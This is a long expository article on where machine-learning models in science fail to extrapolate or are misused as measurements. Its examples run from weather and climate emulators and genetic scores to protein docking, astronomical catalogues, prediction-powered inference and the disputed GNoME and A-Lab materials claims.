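Two studies from October 2026 dispute the conclusion that learned models can't extrapolate. They mainly argue that training on squared error, which smooths forecasts towards the average, makes even a good model miss extremes.

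Suppose tomorrow's possible temperatures follow a bell curve centred on 38 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 38 °C. When such days break the record, they average about 41 °C, so the forecast is on average 3 °C too low. When they pass 42 °C, they average 42.7 °C, and the forecast is on average 4.7 °C too low. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast could not be improved.

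HRES is a single physical simulation, so it does not smooth out extremes in this way. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that on record-breaking days, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of cases. HRES therefore has a smaller error on those days than the ensemble average, although both use the same physics.

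The measured errors also depend on the reference data. Zhang's team mostly scored the learned models against ERA5, but HRES against ECMWF's operational analyses, which are the starting states of HRES forecasts. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both references. The table gives typical errors in two-day forecasts, using the same ERA5 records in every case.

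| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against ECMWF analyses (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against ECMWF analyses (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

Which model forecasts heat best depends on the reference data used to score the forecasts, but HRES forecasts wind best with either reference. The choice of reference can't fully explain Zhang's result on heat, because HRES also beat a version of GraphCast that had been fine-tuned on ECMWF's analyses and scored against them.

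### Tests of ensembles

An ensemble can give a record a 20% chance even if its average forecast is well below the record, so it is a fairer test. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ones from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). For forecasts three days ahead, the learned ensembles' scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by only 14%.

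Between 39% and 45% of the records that occurred, depending on lead time, were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the learned ensembles. The gap was smaller in measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where 62–63% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with about half for the learned ones. Results were mixed when ERA5 was the reference instead.

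Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on the same year. All four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, and three beat it on wind records. For heat, the advantage grew as the threshold rose further above the old record.

A model can earn a good score on rare events mainly by avoiding false alarms. In forecasts two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from cases in which no record occurred. When heat records did occur, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's by the continuous ranked probability score. There were only 28 heat cases at the most extreme threshold, some probably from the same heatwave. For cold, the improvement at that threshold came from cases in which a record did occur.

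So the best learned ensembles are now at least competitive on record heat, which Zhang's results would not have suggested. It is less clear how well they predict the most extreme events, especially strong winds. In June, Dumé (2026) reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang's team was also testing ensembles and suspected they would have similar limits.

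### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

A more direct way to test extrapolation is to remove the extremes from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an older learned weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed every training sample in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This excluded nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of five classes, and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they also trained one version on the full data and another with a quarter of the samples removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept.

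Researchers tested three versions of a weather model on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressures fell below 970 hPa. The two versions trained on strong cyclones predicted the intensification fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. In the version trained without strong cyclones, predicted pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. If a forecast began when the cyclone was already stronger than anything in its training data, this version predicted that the cyclone would weaken. It did as well as the others on ordinary weather and on the cyclones' tracks, so a forecaster would not have detected the problem from its usual scores.

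All versions of the model used the same kind of loss and differed only in their training data, so the objection about averages does not explain this failure. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a failure to extrapolate than the study of records, although it comes from one older model.

The team also removed strong cyclones from the training data for one ocean basin at a time. These versions did much better on Category 5 cyclones in that basin than the version trained without any strong cyclones, though usually not as well as the version trained on everything. The model had apparently learned from strong cyclones in other oceans. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help, probably because they form differently and have different wind patterns.

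Newer models have trained on many strong cyclones, but peak winds are still a weakness. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that WeatherNext 2's underlying model predicted cyclone positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but the model tended to underestimate the storms' strongest winds.

### The Dubai storm

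The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 appears to be a counterexample. ERA5 shows an average of 60 mm in 12 hours over a 100 km square around the city, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi predicted the storm but only about 25 mm of rain.

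Storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. To test whether GraphCast relied on them, the researchers trained it further on altered data. They capped the rainfall in similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm and left the data for Dubai unchanged. The new version still predicted the winds and pressure correctly, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm.

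The researchers call this translocation, meaning that the model applies what it learned in one place to another. The experiment supports that explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment. Capping the rain removes examples and also trains the model to predict that such storms never bring more than 30 mm. That could lower the forecast even if the original model hadn't relied on translocation.

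The Dubai storm was therefore new for the city but not for the training data as a whole. The same is probably true of many of Zhang's records, which were also local. Translocation could be very useful in places with few past observations, but it can't help with an event stronger than any of its kind on Earth. Even within the range of its training data, GraphCast underestimated the heaviest rain. For five storms that brought 90–100 mm in 12 hours, it predicted peaks of only 30–60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm.

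### Climates warmer than the training data

The laws of physics will be the same in a warmer world, so global warming is mostly a covariate shift. But a network trained on past weather has no examples of that world, and reweighting can't supply them. In an early test, *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) altered the starting conditions of a 2017 California storm to match a warmer climate. Within 24 hours, two of the learned models had lost almost all of the added signal, while a physics-based model kept it.

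*AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) describes a common test for learned climate models, in which each model receives the observed sea temperatures and sea ice from 1979 to 2024. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) reports that eight models took part and were also run with the whole ocean surface 2 °C and 4 °C warmer. None received carbon dioxide levels, because the organisers worried about overfitting.

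Several models reproduced the main features of past climate and its response to El Niño. But the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* reports that some underestimated the warming to date, and that the models gave different responses to a uniformly warmer ocean.

*Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) suggests why past warming is difficult to emulate. A physics-based model warms when its ocean does, even with carbon dioxide held at pre-industrial levels. ACE2.1, a newer version of the emulator ACE2, did not properly learn this link. Versions of ACE2 that did receive carbon dioxide levels seem to have relied more on the gas's steady rise than on sea temperature. The two rose together during the training years, so a network can't easily separate their effects using the historical record.

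This shortcut fails when the two no longer rise together. In 2024 Spencer Clark and colleagues joined ACE2 to a simple ocean model and trained it on physics-based simulations with normal, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide. It worked well at three times the normal level, which lies between levels in its training data. But when the team suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the simulated air jumped almost immediately to its final, hot state. A real ocean would take years to warm, and the jump violated conservation of energy.

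In its developers' tests, the hybrid model NeuralGCM gave plausible results with oceans 1 °C and 2 °C warmer, but not with oceans 4 °C warmer. Training on simulations of hotter climates, as Clark's team did, is one way to supply the missing examples.

### Genetic scores and ancestry

In genetics, a shift can occur between groups of people living at the same time. A polygenic score estimates a person's inherited tendency towards a trait, such as height or heart disease, by adding up the small effects of many variants:

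$$\text{score} = \sum_j \beta_j\, g_j$$

Here $g_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and $\beta_j$ is the variant's effect as estimated in an earlier study. In 2019 Alicia Martin and colleagues calculated that about 79% of the participants in such studies had European ancestry. They built scores for 17 traits from European participants in UK Biobank and tested them on other people. On average, the scores were about half as accurate for people of East Asian ancestry as for Europeans, and less than a quarter as accurate for people of African ancestry.

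Part of this is covariate shift, because some variants are common in one population and rare in another. The rest involves a change in the rule that relates variants to the trait. Most variants in a score are only markers, which people tend to inherit together with a nearby variant that affects the trait (the causal variant). The correlation between the two, $r$, differs between populations, and the marker captures a share $r^2$ of the causal variant's contribution. A marker with a correlation of 0.9 in the original population captures 81% there, but only 9% in a population where the correlation is 0.3, even if the causal variant has the same effect in both.

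In 2020 Ying Wang and colleagues estimated that, for traits such as body mass index, differences in these links and in variant frequencies explain 70–80% of the loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry. The rest could come from differences in environment or in the effects of the causal variants.

In 2023 Yi Ding and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily, with no sharp boundary between groups, as a person's genetic distance from the training population increased. This held even among people of European ancestry. Hakhamanesh Mostafavi and colleagues showed in 2020 that accuracy can also vary with age, sex and income within a single ancestry group. Reweighting can do little when a study includes hardly anyone from a population. Recruiting more people from that population is more reliable.

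### Binding sites that no longer bind

AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict how a protein and a small molecule, such as a drug, fit together. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether four of these models had learned the physics involved. One test case was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel.

The researchers replaced the amino acids lining the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another version, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the site. The models mostly still placed ATP in its original position, sometimes with overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The models failed similarly when the researchers altered other proteins or changed the small molecules so that they should no longer fit.

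These models learn from experimental structures of molecules bound to proteins, so they have almost no examples of failed binding. They also have to give every molecule a position. A predicted position is therefore not evidence that the molecule binds. But a model that had learned the physics should at least have moved ATP out of a blocked site.

Such extreme alterations are rare in practice, and the models may do much better on proteins and drugs that resemble those in their training data. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested this in 2025 on about 2,600 structures published after the models' training data ended. Accuracy fell as the structures became less similar to the training data. This is especially a problem for research on drug resistance, which often arises because a mutation changes the binding site while the rest of the protein stays the same.

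## Can a model's output be used as if it were a measurement?

Scientists can go wrong by treating a model's predictions as measurements, even when new data match the training data perfectly. The problem arises when they use the predictions to calculate something else, such as a trend or the share of objects above some limit, because an error too small to matter for one star can dominate a result based on a million stars.

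### Predictions are too close to the average

Training on squared error pulls predictions towards the average, which is also why some weather models blur storms. The effect on later statistics is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a property of stars, $Y$, follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A model explains 64% of that variance. By squared error, the best prediction for a star, $\hat{Y}$, is the average of $Y$ among all stars with the same data. The total variance then splits into the variance of the predictions and the variance left around them:

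$$\underbrace{\text{Var}(Y)}_{1} = \underbrace{\text{Var}(\hat{Y})}_{0.64} + \underbrace{\text{average variance around the prediction}}_{0.36}$$

The predictions therefore have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.64}$, or 0.8. If they also follow a bell curve, a value of 2 is 2 standard deviations above the average for the true values, but 2/0.8 = 2.5 for the predictions:

$$P(Y>2) = 2.3\% \qquad P(\hat{Y}>2) = P(Z>2.5) = 0.6\%$$

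where $Z$ is a standard normal quantity. Among a million stars, about 22,800 have a value above 2, but the model puts only about 6,200 there.

The usual checks miss this. The average of all the predictions is correct, and stars with a prediction of 1 have true values that average 1. The error appears only when stars are grouped by their true value. Stars with a true value of 2 have an average prediction of 1.28.

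Rescaling the predictions does not solve the problem in general, because a correction that works for one question can make the answer to another less accurate. Dividing all the predictions by 0.64 brings the average prediction for those stars back to 2, but it also raises the standard deviation to 1.25, and 5.5% of the predictions are then above 2.

Noise in a model's inputs is a common cause. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, shows that for a straight-line relationship, noise shrinks the fitted slope, and with it the range of the predictions, by a factor of

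$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+(\sigma_x/\sigma_{\text{range}})^2}$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the size of the noise and $\sigma_{\text{range}}$ is the true spread of the input. Noise three-quarters as large as the spread gives a factor of 0.64, as in the example above. At a given wavelength, stars' spectra typically vary in brightness by at most 10%. Noise of 1% then compresses the range of predictions by 1%, but noise of 10%, which is common for distant stars, halves it. Using many wavelengths together reduces this compression but does not eliminate it.

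More training data and more accurate labels do not help, because the problem lies in the inputs. Nor does a more flexible model. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025) reports that a neural network with more than 4,000 weights compressed its predictions just as much as a straight-line fit. Ting's remedy is to treat the true inputs as unknowns and estimate them along with the weights. It works best when the noise in the inputs is less than about half the spread of their true values.

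### Hogg and Villar's argument

Astronomers have published many catalogues of predicted stellar ages, distances and compositions. Hogg and Villar (2024) argue in *Position* that these predictions are unsafe for most of the studies people want to do with them. They use machine learning themselves, and conclude that it is both good and bad for the natural sciences.

They start from the premise that machine learning and science judge success differently. A machine-learning model counts as good if it predicts held-out data well, however it works internally. Scientists mostly want to know about things they can't observe directly, such as the interior of the Sun, and they expect a theory to agree with other well-tested theories as well as with the data.

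Hogg and Villar therefore accept machine learning for the parts of a project that have to work but nobody needs to understand. One such part is making fast decisions, such as which collisions to keep at the Large Hadron Collider, provided the team preserves the exact model so others can later study its biases. They also accept it for finding unusual objects and suggesting materials to test in the laboratory.

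They are most enthusiastic about using it to model nuisances. For example, astronomers mapping the faint radiation left over from the early universe have to subtract the glow of the Milky Way, but they don't need to understand it. Using a very flexible model can even make a claim more cautious. If even that model can't account for a signal as an instrument fault, the signal is more likely to be real.

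One objection to using predicted labels as measurements is that each label mixes information about the object with information about the training set as a whole. Random errors average out over many objects, but a shared bias does not. Suppose predicted ages have a random error of 2 billion years and a bias of 0.2 billion. For one star, the bias is small compared with the random error. For the average of 10,000 stars, the random error falls to $2/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.02 billion years, while the bias is still 0.2 billion, ten times as large.

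Hogg and Villar demonstrate this with invented stars whose average age falls with distance from the centre of the galaxy. They trained a network to predict age from 4,096 artificial spectra, and its predictions for held-out stars were imprecise but showed no obvious bias. They then predicted ages for 100,000 more stars from the same distribution and plotted the average age at each distance. Towards the ends of the range, the result was wrong by about 30 times its apparent uncertainty. The 4,096 measured ages alone gave a less precise answer that was consistent with the truth. Hogg and Villar advise using only the training set in such a case.

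One objection is that these spectra contained little information about age. Hogg and Villar agree that the bias shrinks when the spectra contain more information, but reply that weak information is normal in work on stellar ages. The size of the problem depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If the model in the first example explained 99% of the variance, the predicted share above 2 would be 2.2%, close to the true 2.3%.

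A better reply is that scientists can measure the bias and subtract it. Hogg and Villar say this is impossible in general, because there are seldom enough labelled objects to measure the bias accurately. Many catalogues do have too few, but this is a practical limit that more labels can remove. In their example, the 2,048 held-out stars were a random sample with known ages, so Hogg and Villar could have used them to estimate a correction.

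### Emulators and expected answers

Hogg and Villar also warn about emulators. They imagine two large cosmology experiments that both rely on an emulator because the full simulations require too much computation. One experiment finds what everyone expected, and the other finds something very surprising about neutrinos. A small fault in the emulator could have affected either result, but scientists are much more likely to check the surprising one, so errors that support existing beliefs tend to survive.

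Any simulation that takes a lot of computation has this problem, but Hogg and Villar argue that an emulator makes it worse, because the emulator speeds up the original analysis while the check still takes a lot of computation. The check also matters more, since an emulator does not reproduce the simulation exactly.

Hogg and Villar conclude that the only full solution is to repeat every analysis with the original simulations, which would make the emulator pointless. That seems too pessimistic. A team could commit in advance to running a few full simulations close to its final answer, whatever that was. Hogg and Villar rightly say that no limited set of tests can catch every fault, but this one would at least give expected and surprising results the same scrutiny.

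### Distances to billions of galaxies

Cosmologists rely heavily on predicted labels because they need distances to far more galaxies than they can take spectra of. A spectrum gives an accurate redshift but requires a lot of telescope time. For most of the tens of billions of galaxies that the Rubin Observatory will detect, astronomers will have only photometric redshifts, which they estimate from brightness in a few colour bands.

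One use is in weak lensing, where matter between a galaxy and the Earth slightly distorts the galaxy's apparent shape. Astronomers sort galaxies into a few groups by estimated redshift and compare the distortions to learn how matter has clumped together over time. They can tolerate large errors for single galaxies, but they need a very accurate average redshift for each group. *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (Aubourg, Avestruz and colleagues, 2026) gives the target for the error in this average as $0.002\times(1+z)$ for Rubin's first year of data, where $z$ is the redshift, so at a redshift of 1 the average may be wrong by only 0.004.

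The main obstacle is the training set, because astronomers mostly have spectra for galaxies that are bright, nearby or rich in strong spectral features, while many of the galaxies in lensing studies are faint. Dey, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Spectroscopy with DESI for Photometric Redshift Training and Calibration*, explain why bright galaxies are poor substitutes for faint ones. Galaxies change over cosmic time, so bright galaxies at a given redshift do not show the full range of colours of faint ones. Two galaxies with the same colours but different brightness can also have different redshifts.

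Each estimation method also builds in its own assumptions about which redshifts are likely. Aubourg and colleagues describe these assumptions as opaque and hard to quantify, which makes it difficult to combine results from different methods. Adding up the uncertain estimates for individual galaxies can then give the wrong distribution for the group, much as in Hogg and Villar's example.

Astronomers therefore calibrate the groups separately, in several ways:

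- They sort galaxies into cells of similar colour, give each cell the redshifts of its members that have spectra, and reduce the weight of cells with few spectra or drop them.
- They compare positions on the sky. Galaxies at similar redshifts cluster together, so if a group tends to lie near galaxies with a known redshift, many of its members are probably at that redshift too.
- They model the whole population of galaxies at once and fit it to all the observed colours, without first estimating a redshift for each galaxy.

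Fisher, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Photometric Redshift Calibration of Weak Lensing Surveys for the DESI DR2*, reweight galaxies in COSMOS, a well-studied patch of sky where many galaxies have spectra from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona. A neural network estimates the probability $p$ that a galaxy of a given brightness and colour was chosen for a spectrum, and each chosen galaxy gets a weight of $1/p$.

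Where $p$ is below a set limit, the team avoids very large weights by counting every galaxy once and using the best redshift available. This is often a photometric redshift based on many more colour bands, so the calibration still depends partly on other predictions for the types of galaxy that are hardest to observe.

The method gives the average redshift of each group to within about 0.01, not counting some other sources of error. This error is more than twice Rubin's target at a redshift of 1. Fisher and colleagues note that an error of this size can affect conclusions about cosmology, including the value of $S_8$, a measure of how clumpy matter is.

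Calibration has already changed a cosmological result. Clumpiness measurements from the Kilo-Degree Survey, a European lensing survey, had disagreed with predictions based on the Planck satellite's observations of the early universe. Some cosmologists took such disagreements as possible signs of new physics. Dey and colleagues report that the survey's final analysis greatly reduced the conflict because it used more and better spectra and improved calibration. *The Power of DESI for Photometric Redshift Calibration* (2025) recalibrated an earlier release of the same survey and found that the mean redshifts of its groups moved by −0.028 on average, nearly three times the shift that Fisher and colleagues consider important. The matter isn't settled, as Fisher and colleagues also find a mild disagreement with the redshifts in the final release.

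More spectra of faint galaxies would help most. Dey and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20,000 would be enough for Rubin, if the spectra covered galaxies as faint as those in the survey and astronomers restricted the choice of targets as little as possible. In a trial on 4,863 targets, DESI needed about twice as long as telescopes with mirrors more than twice as wide. It can observe about 30 times as many galaxies at once as those telescopes can.

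### Prediction-powered inference

When scientists do have a representative labelled sample, they can correct a statistic directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method, based on older ideas from survey statistics. For an average, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i)}_{\text{average prediction on all the data}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i)-Y_i\bigr)}_{\text{average error on the labelled sample}}$$

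where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{X}_i$ are the $N$ unlabelled items, and $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the $n$ labelled items and their labels.

Suppose a model classifies 12% of a million galaxy images as spirals. Experts label 1,000 other images, chosen at random, and find that 10% are spirals, but the model classifies 13% of them as spirals. The model's share is 3 percentage points too high on those images, so the corrected estimate for the million images is 9%.

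The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the model's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its predictions. Say that 4% of the labelled images are false positives and 1% are false negatives. The error is then +1 for 4% of the images, −1 for 1% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.04 + 0.01 − 0.03² = 0.0491. With a million unlabelled images, the second term is tiny, and the interval is about ±1.4 points. The expert labels alone have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which gives ±1.9 points. To match the corrected estimate, the experts would have had to label about 1,800 images instead of 1,000.

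Treating the predictions as measurements would have given an estimate of 12%, with an interval of ±0.06 percentage points. That looks far more precise than the other two estimates, but both of their intervals exclude 12%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on already labelled datasets by hiding most of the labels. The table shows how many labels were needed to establish a finding.

| Finding | With predictions | Labels alone |
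|---|---|---|
| More than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| Chemical modifications of proteins are linked to regions with no fixed shape | 316 | 799 |
| The Amazon lost forest between 2000 and 2015 | 21 | 35 |
| The median activity of a gene with yeast promoters is above a set level | 764 | 900 |

In each case, treating the predictions as true gave an interval that did not contain the real value. The protein example used AlphaFold's predicted structures to identify regions with no fixed shape, and the uncorrected analysis greatly overestimated the link.

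The correction applies to one statistic at a time and leaves the individual predictions unchanged, so a catalogue's makers can't apply it once for all users. An astronomer who wants the share of stars above some age needs a different correction from one who wants the average age, although both corrections can be calculated from the same labelled stars.

### When the correction fails

Prediction-powered inference works with any model, however poor, but *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements. The labelled and unlabelled items must come from the same population, the model must have been trained on other data, and every item must have all the inputs the model needs.

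Song and colleagues tested what happens when researchers break the second rule. They predicted house prices, then estimated how prices relate to income and nighttime light. When the model had trained on the same labelled houses that supplied the correction, its errors on them were unrealistically small. When the training data included 1,000 of those houses and 1,000 others, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time. With separate training data, the intervals contained it about 90% of the time.

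Someone who downloads a catalogue may not be able to find out which objects the model trained on. Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that published datasets often hide the processing choices behind them, so users can't include the resulting uncertainty in their own conclusions. Researchers without a separately trained model can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which splits the labelled data as in cross-validation, so the model that predicts an item has never trained on it.

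Violations of the first rule are harder to correct. When Song and colleagues made expensive houses more likely to have a label, every method gave biased results, including the analysis that ignored the predictions. Weights can correct for this if the chance of a label depends only on known inputs. Photometric redshifts are difficult partly because that condition often fails. Whether a spectrum yields a reliable redshift can depend on the redshift itself.

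Poor predictions also add noise, which can make the interval wider than the one from the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) adds a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of the predictions when they contain little information. With this factor, the intervals in the house-price test with separate training data were only slightly narrower than those from labels alone, so the gain can be small even when the method works properly.

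### Simulation-based inference

Sometimes there are no labelled observations of the quantity of interest. Cosmologists have no sample of real universes with known matter densities, but they can simulate universes with different densities. For most such simulations, they cannot calculate the probability of the observed data at a given density, which ordinary statistical methods require.

Simulation-based inference avoids that calculation. Scientists draw many values of the unknown quantity $\theta$ from a prior, the range of values they consider plausible beforehand, and run the simulation once for each. In one common version, they then train a neural network on the pairs of values and simulated data. The trained network takes any new data $x$ and gives a posterior, which is a probability for each possible value of $\theta$. The scientists then apply it to the real observations.

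The result comes with an error bar, as a measurement would, but the error bar is also a prediction and may be too small. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested leading methods on a range of problems and found that they can produce overconfident posteriors. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) argues that overconfidence does much more harm than the opposite error, because a posterior that is too narrow can rule out the correct answer, while one that is too wide wastes some of the data.

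Both works measure overconfidence with expected coverage. Scientists draw a value of $\theta$ from the prior, simulate data from it, and check whether the network's 95% region contains the value they started with. They repeat this many times and calculate the share of successes:

$$\text{coverage} = P\bigl(\theta \in \text{95\% region}(x)\bigr)$$

A 95% credible region should contain the true value in 95% of simulated trials. If the posteriors are bell curves with the right centre on average but half the correct width, the region extends only 0.98 true standard deviations each way, and coverage falls to 67%. About 1,800 trials are enough to measure a coverage near 95% to within one percentage point. This takes little computation when a trained network can process each simulation in an instant, but it can take a great deal for methods that need a new calculation for each dataset.

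Good coverage is necessary but not enough. A network that returned the prior for every input would have exactly 95% coverage, so scientists also need to check that the posteriors are narrow enough to be useful. Coverage is also an average, so a network's intervals can be too narrow for some values of $\theta$ and too wide for others.

The test also uses only simulated data, so it cannot reveal a fault in the simulation. If real galaxies differ from simulated ones in some way that affects the network, the posterior can be narrow and wrong even if the network passes the coverage test perfectly. Aubourg and colleagues list the robustness of simulation-based inference among the problems that Rubin's dark-energy researchers should work on first.

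## Where have claims gone beyond the evidence?

Even when a model passes every test of accuracy, its developers or supporters can overstate what it shows. The retracted cancer microbiome paper relied on faulty data, and many claims about fast fluid solvers relied on comparisons with weak baselines. In the cases below, by contrast, much of the computing worked as intended, but people presented predictions as discoveries, treated labels as established knowledge, or took accuracy as evidence of understanding.

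### Millions of predicted crystals

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe GNoME, a set of neural networks from Google DeepMind that predict a crystal's energy from its atoms. Chemists call a crystal stable if no competing crystal, or mixture of crystals, made from the same atoms has a lower energy:

$$E_d = E_{\text{crystal}} - E_{\text{best competitor}}$$

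A negative $E_d$ means the crystal is stable. If a crystal has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom and its best competitor has −0.96, $E_d$ is −0.04. If someone later finds a competitor at −1.02, the crystal no longer counts as stable.

The team generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by altering known crystals. It used the networks to select the most promising ones, then calculated their energies with density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical method. These energies became training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of selected candidates that were stable according to DFT rose from less than 6% to more than 80%. The search produced 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to all previously known materials, and 381,000 of them remained stable when also compared with one another.

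The abstract of Merchant and colleagues' paper calls their 381,000 calculated structures "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". Basita Das, a materials scientist quoted in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026), counts something as a discovery only once she has made it and confirmed what it is. Merchant and colleagues found that 736 of their structures matched crystals that other laboratories had made independently. These matches show that the method can predict real crystals, but they provide little evidence about the other 99.8%, most of which nobody has tried to make.

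Two experimental chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri, then examined the lists in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They picked ten of the stable entries at random and found that all ten had close structural counterparts in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main record of experimentally known crystals. Based on this sample, probably at least 74% of the stable entries have such counterparts. About 11% of all the entries contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so scarce that a ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram.

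The chemists found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful, but they judged the overall compositions credible and the underlying approach sound. A new combination of elements in a familiar structure can still be a new compound, so their sample doesn't show that all ten were already known. Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media in 2024 that it stood by all the paper's claims, and pointed to the hundreds of predicted materials that other scientists had made.

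### Why the predicted crystals are too orderly

One GNoME entry places terbium and samarium at separate positions in the crystal, although the two metals have the same charge and nearly the same size. In a real sample, they would almost certainly share those positions at random. Chemists call this disorder, and the disordered version often belongs to a known family of compounds.

DFT calculations usually describe a crystal at absolute zero, where disorder brings no advantage. At higher temperatures, the stable form is the one with the lowest free energy:

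$$F = E - TS$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $S$ is the entropy, which measures how many arrangements are possible. If two metals in equal amounts mix at random, the entropy is $k\ln 2$ per shared position, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this lowers the free energy by 0.076 eV per position. Ordering therefore has to save more than 0.076 eV to be stable in the furnace, while at absolute zero any saving is enough.

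In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (2025), Jakob, Walsh and colleagues trained a classifier on known crystals to predict this kind of mixing from composition alone. It classified 90% of its test set correctly and labelled 80–84% of GNoME's entries as probably disordered. The GNoME figure is uncertain because many of the compositions are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The team adds that such databases are still valuable, partly because chemists can use an ordered version of a material to estimate some properties of the disordered one.

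### The robot laboratory

On the same day as the GNoME paper, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its A-Lab had made 41 new compounds, out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine-learning models identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) went through the results one compound at a time in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new. The table shows what they found in the 36 samples they counted as claimed full successes. Some samples had several problems, and only one had none.

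| Problem | Samples |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very badly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the database | 3 |

One target was Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide in which magnesium and nickel should occupy separate positions. That ordering would add a peak to the X-ray pattern at about 21°, but the peak was missing. The spacing of the atoms also pointed to an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for decades. The repeating unit is 4.214 Å wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in pure nickel oxide. In the sample it was 4.203 Å, about 26% of the way towards nickel oxide, which is close to what a simple mixture would give if a quarter of its metal atoms were nickel, as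 in Mg₃NiO₄. Five other products were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment whose history goes back to ancient Egypt.

In January 2026, the A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) published an *Author Correction* explaining that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the X-ray evidence for the other four inconclusive.

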